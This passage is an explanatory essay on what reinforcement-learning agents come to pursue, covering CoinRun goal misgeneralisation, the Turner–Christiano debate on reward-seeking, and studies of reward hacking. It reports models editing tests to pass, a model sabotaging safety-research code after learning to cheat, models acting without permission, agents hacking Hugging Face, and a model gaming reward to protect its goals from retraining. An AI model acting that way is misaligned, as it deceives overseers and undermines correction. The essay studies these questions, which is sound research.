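The predictions are also less reliable for problems unlike those in training. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing. The predictions were accurate for maths but often inaccurate for programming and planning. The S-shaped curve and a simpler one, which rises in proportion to log C and never levels off, both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the maths-only run stayed closer to the simpler curve, while the run that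 also included programming levelled off. A good fit to the early part of a run therefore doesn't show whether progress is about to slow down.

These curves predict how often a model will succeed at a certain kind of problem, not how else it will behave. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests after training had shown that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

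## CoinRun and the dispute over whether trained agents seek reward

A high score in familiar situations doesn't determine what an agent will do in unfamiliar ones. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on any number of them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, reports that with enough levels and enough training, agents learn a nearly optimal policy for all of them.

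In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random place within reach. The agents still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

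Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills outside its training conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. If the agent had got stuck or run into a monster, that would have been a failure of skill instead. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The CoinRun agent earns a low reward, even though the reward function is what its designers wanted.

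When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents went for the coin much more reliably, and a larger share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment but varied the range of coin positions instead. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

Even the agents that never saw a misplaced coin may not have ignored the coin completely. An agent that can't see the coin still bumps into it sometimes, but Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed it less often than such an agent would. *CoinRun* (2023), which trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, also found a small advantage of 3.63% for its standard agent. The paper suggests that this agent may simply have become better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

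### Why the proofs don't cover the moved coin

A table that meets the conditions of the convergence theorems does not have this problem, because the agent has tried every action in every state and the entries are correct wherever the coin lies. If the coin never appears on the left in training, the entries for levels with the coin on the left keep their starting values, and the theorems do not apply to them.

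A network can choose actions in levels it has never seen, but the training reward may be compatible with several different choices. Suppose an agent can only run left or right, and two numbers describe the level. The first is 1 if the end of the level is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The second is 0.3 if the coin is to the right and −0.3 if it is to the left, with smaller values because the coin is smaller and harder to see. The agent multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get the logarithm of the odds that it runs right.

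In training, the end and the coin are both to the right, so every update changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 0.3. Suppose the weights start at zero and reach 5 and 1.5 by the end of training. The score is then 5 + 0.45 = 5.45, and the agent runs right 99.6% of the time. With the coin on the left, the score is 5 − 0.45 = 4.55, and the agent still runs right 99.0% of the time.

Weights of 0 and 18.2 would produce the same behaviour in every training level, but an agent with those weights would run left 99.6% of the time if the coin were on the left. Both pairs of weights earn the same reward in these training levels, so the reward can't favour either one. Gradient ascent arrives at the first pair because the end of the level gives a stronger signal, which is unrelated to what the designers rewarded. If some training levels had the coin on the left, the second pair would earn more reward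 and training would favour it.

Agents don't always stop relying on location as soon as training gives them a reason to. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers instead scattered the cheese over a small region near that corner, heading for the corner no longer always worked, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

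### What the CoinRun agent pursues

"Keep moving right" describes the agents' behaviour better than "reach the wall at the end, where the coin used to be". Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agents ran on through it all 114 times they reached it.

PPO's value network, by contrast, gave its highest estimates when the agent stood just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The agent's two networks had therefore generalised differently, and neither had learned the coin as the goal.

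Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for whether an agent pursues a goal. It compares the explanation that the agent is approximately maximising some reward function with the explanation that it is following a fixed rule without a goal. The test assigns each explanation a probability by averaging over many possible reward functions or rules. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while one that had only memorised a route and got lost had about 7%. The result depends on which reward functions and rules the researchers consider likely beforehand, and the calculation becomes infeasible in large environments.

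Additional assumptions in the algorithm can lead to the intended behaviour without additional rewards. *CoinRun* describes an agent that generalised correctly after it kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved, even though it received no information about its reward there. Its algorithm was designed to extend concepts to new situations, which ordinary PPO is not.

### Turner's argument

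Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we can't expect a sufficiently capable agent to pursue reward itself. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, a cleaning robot that is a reward optimiser would press its own reward button rather than put rubbish in the bin. The definition concerns behaviour, so the agent needn't represent reward explicitly.

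Turner considers the convergence theorems because they seem to support the opposite view. Suppose taking a drug on the other side of the world would bring an enormous reward. Value iteration carries that reward back one step at a time until it reaches the agent's present state, and the agent sets off to get the drug. An algorithm that was certain to find an optimal policy would force the agent towards any large enough reward, whatever the agent had done before.

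Whether the distant reward is large enough depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a reward of one million that is 600 steps away is worth about 2,400 now. Staying at home and earning 1 per step forever is worth 100, so the agent should travel. If the distant reward is only 1,000, it is worth about 2.4 now, and the agent should stay.

But a learner that doesn't know the rules has to find the drug before it can learn what it is worth. The theorems assume that the agent tries everything, which guarantees that it finds the drug. Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself, as the lock that jams for good illustrates. He concludes that the theorems don't apply to real agents "even in spirit", because real agents won't explore that way.

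With the same algorithm and the same rewards, a single chance event during exploration can determine what an agent learns to do. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for binning rubbish and 100 for pressing its reward button, and at first has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button in each episode. It learns by plain policy gradient with a step size of 0.1, and subtracts its usual reward of 1 from each reward it gets. There is a 90% chance that it never presses the button in 100,000 episodes, in which case its policy doesn't change. But one press adds 2 × 0.1 × 99 = 19.8 to the logarithm of the odds of pressing it, and the robot then presses it more than 99% of the time.

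Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. He expects the agent would then leave it alone. Training has reinforced whatever went on in its network when it binned rubbish, so it pursues clean rooms. It can foresee that pressing the button would make it pursue button presses instead, which would leave the rooms dirty.

In September 2023, he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment. The proofs for policy gradient methods don't support the opposite view, because a robot that never starts next to its button doesn't meet their condition on starting states.

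The argument shows that the theorems don't imply that a trained agent must be a reward optimiser, but trained agents could still be reward optimisers for other reasons. Turner's claim that they won't be rests on his account of what reward reinforces, which is plausible but isn't a theorem.

### Three claims about reward

People who say that reinforcement learning "maximises reward" may mean any of three things, and the CoinRun agent shows that they can come apart:

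| Claim | Is it true of the CoinRun agent? |
|---|---|
| Training selects for reward | Yes. PPO's updates favour actions that led to more reward than expected. |
| The policy scores near the maximum | Yes on levels like those in training, no when the coin moves. |
| The agent wants reward | No. It runs past the coin, which is the only source of reward. |

"Wants reward" here means only that the agent is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Saying that training selects for reward is close to describing how the algorithms work. Whether a policy scores near the maximum has to be measured, and it varies from problem to problem.

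The most controversial step is the inference that an agent selected for getting reward will want reward. Turner answers it with an example in which an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for having many descendants but produced humans who care about food, friends and many other things.

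### When the reward and the task come apart a little

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputes this in a comment under Turner's essay. He writes that if a system understands the world well, it will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects training to select the reward-seeking policy over time. Gradient descent doesn't always find the best policy, but he thinks the fact that a policy earns more reward is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to find it.

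Christiano also denies that this depends on unusual exploration. In Turner's example, reward and task differ only at a button that the agent may never press. In practice they differ slightly almost everywhere, because human raters make mistakes and automatic tests miss errors. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden describes an agent that can nearly always do a little better by working out which action a person will rate highest.

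A strategy that is rare at first can overtake a common one with only a small advantage in reward. Suppose an agent has two actions: doing the task well, which earns 0.90 on average, and doing whatever the grader will like, which earns 0.95. If the agent uses natural policy gradient with exact averages and a step size of 1, and the second action starts with a probability of one in a thousand, it becomes more likely than the first after about 138 updates. A real network doesn't choose between two ready-made strategies, though, and learning to please the grader on one kind of task may not carry over to others.

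The CoinRun experiment fits Christiano's point in one respect. When the coin was moved in 2% of levels, agents lost reward by running past it, and training then produced agents that went for it. But collecting coins was also the task, so we can't tell from those agents whether a network would come to pursue coins or reward. Christiano also assumes a sophisticated understanding that a network that learned to play one video game lacks.

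He also finds the comparison with evolution unconvincing. Human brains seem to contain much more than a reward-driven learner, so the fact that people don't simply pursue their internal reward is weak evidence about artificial agents. People do have a fairly strong desire for children and grandchildren who thrive, and he would expect further selection to strengthen it.

Turner replies that an agent can influence which experiences it learns from. Suppose an agent has always received a reward of 1 for raspberries, and a maze now contains a blueberry that would give a reward of 100. If the agent understood its own training, it would see that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries more and raspberries less in future, so it would stay out of the maze. Jacob Cannell objects that an agent able to predict this could also predict the larger reward, and would go and get it.

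Cannell's objection assumes that the agent ranks its plans by predicted reward. If it ranks them by learned values that favour raspberries, it can predict the larger reward and still decline it. The disagreement is therefore about how training leads an agent to rank its plans. The convergence theorems don't address this, because they concern which actions an agent takes, not how it chooses them.

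### Agents that plan

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objects that Turner's argument leaves out *model-based* agents, which are the ones that matter most. A model-based agent uses a model of its environment to predict what its actions will lead to, and can plan towards a reward it has never received, without first pressing the button by chance.

Branwen's main example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible sequences of moves, and a neural network to estimate how promising each position is. According to Branwen, the network only saves time. With enough searching, the program reaches the ends of games, where the rules determine who has won, and those results correct any errors in the network's estimates.

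He also points to how such programs play. Their reward depends on winning and not on the margin, so they give up pieces or territory when they are ahead if this makes the win more certain, and take big risks when they are behind. An agent that had merely learned to pursue captures, because they often preceded wins, wouldn't do this.

Model-free training might also produce agents that plan, even though the training algorithm does not. An agent that can look ahead adapts after a single surprise, while one that relies on past reinforcement has to fail many times before it changes its behaviour. If planning earns more reward, training that selects for reward should favour networks that plan.

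Turner accepts that a system optimises reward if most of its strength comes from searching explicitly for reward. He doesn't think this describes AlphaZero, whose search relies heavily on a network trained on past results. Branwen's guarantee holds only in the limit, since it requires a search that eventually covers the whole game, and no computer can do this for chess or Go.

Chess also can't test Turner's definition, because the program gets its reward by winning and never has to choose between the two. A planner would be a reward optimiser if its model included the computer that records its reward and it ranked plans by what that computer would record. If it ranked plans by the predicted cleanliness of a room, it would be just as good at planning but would leave the button alone. Branwen's argument is strongest for systems whose designers build in the search for reward. It doesn't establish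 what a planner produced by training would search for.

### Theorems as rough guides

Some defenders of the usual view concede that the conditions of the proofs fail but think the proofs remain informative. They argue that nobody would use reinforcement learning if agents regularly ended up far from where their designers placed the reward. Physicists use equations for frictionless surfaces to describe real ones, and a theorem that assumes unlimited exploration may likewise roughly describe the policy that training approaches.

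Much evidence, such as the steady gains of language models in training, supports this as a claim about scores. The approximation also improves where its conditions nearly hold, for example when an agent has a fast simulator and meets most situations many times. But training can level off far below the optimum. We can estimate how far friction will move a real result from the ideal one, but no comparable estimate exists for deep reinforcement learning.

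The analogy is weaker as a claim about what agents pursue. An approximately optimal policy behaves almost optimally in the situations that occur in training, and the CoinRun agent did. We could use the theorems to predict what it does in other situations only if training had covered those too. Turner makes a similar point. He prefers to say that a network reliably reaches a certain place, because that is what we observe, and to leave open why.

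### What reward hacking can tell us

Reward hacking looks like direct evidence that agents want reward. A coding model that edits the tests so that its faulty program passes has chosen reward over the task. But if editing tests earned reward in training, the model may be repeating a habit, as the CoinRun agent kept running right. To tell the possible motives apart, researchers have to change the situation:

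| What the model has learned | It finds a new way to fake a pass | It learns that passing tests no longer earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of editing test files | Doesn't use it | Keeps editing |
| To make tests pass | Uses it | Keeps editing |
| To get reward | Uses it | Stops editing |

A model may have learned a mixture of these. A model with an unrelated long-term goal could also behave like the one in the last row, if it expects a high reward to prevent further training from changing its goal.

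Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking provides some evidence of this kind. The researchers gave a language model texts that described ways of cheating on programming tests, and then trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

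A narrow habit of cheating on tests can't explain why the misbehaviour spread. A desire for reward doesn't explain it well either, since sabotaging the safety code earned no reward. Above all, rewarding the same cheating led to different behaviour elsewhere, depending on how the instructions described the cheating. This supports Turner's view that the reward function alone doesn't determine what a model learns to pursue, though other training might still produce a reward optimiser.

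Observations from outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that, in METR's reconstruction, the agents' main motive was to understand how their test's scorer worked. An agent that wanted reward would have good reason to study the scorer, but so would one that wanted to pass the test, or one that had learned that knowing the scorer helps with most tasks. It would help to know what the agents' training had rewarded. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says future inquiries should examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

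### Predicting which motives training selects

Recent work tries to predict motives before such incidents occur. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from the research organisation Redwood Research, starts from the premise that a pattern in a network gains influence if the actions it favours earn reward. The post calls a pattern a motivation for X if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to X. Redwood Research stresses that this is a way to predict what a model will do, and doesn't imply that the network contains a part structured like a motive or a belief.

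Models with very different motives can earn a high reward in training. One might seek reward itself. Another might have an almost arbitrary long-term goal and see that a high reward will get it deployed. A third might have a patchwork of habits that each work in their own context. The reward therefore can't determine which of these motives training produces.

*Physics of RL* gives a simple model of why varied training could favour reward-seeking. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task equally often. A pattern that is useful for only one of them gets reinforced in at most 1% of episodes, while a pattern of working out what earns reward can be useful in all of them. This difference matters only if what the model learns about working out rewards on one task carries over to the others. Turner had raised the same possibility in 2022, when discussing agents that both solve mazes and write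 sonnets.

However, a language model can also learn to follow its instructions, a motive that applies to every task just as reward-seeking does. Following instructions earns less reward only when the grader rewards something other than what the model was instructed to do, so the balance between the two motives should depend on how often that happens in training and how much reward is at stake. Christiano's point about small differences applies here too, but developers can measure and reduce this difference.

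Reward-seeking is a plausible motive for a trained model because it is simple and leads directly to high reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, argues that the same is true of a family of related motives, which aim at other parts of the process by which training selects behaviour. These motives could lead to the same actions in training but different ones once a model is in use.

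None of this work yet predicts which motive a particular training run will produce. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out an important influence on an AI's motives, the AI's own reflection. A network that plays CoinRun can't reconsider why it runs to the right, but a language model that reasons at length about its situation might change what it pursues without any further reward.
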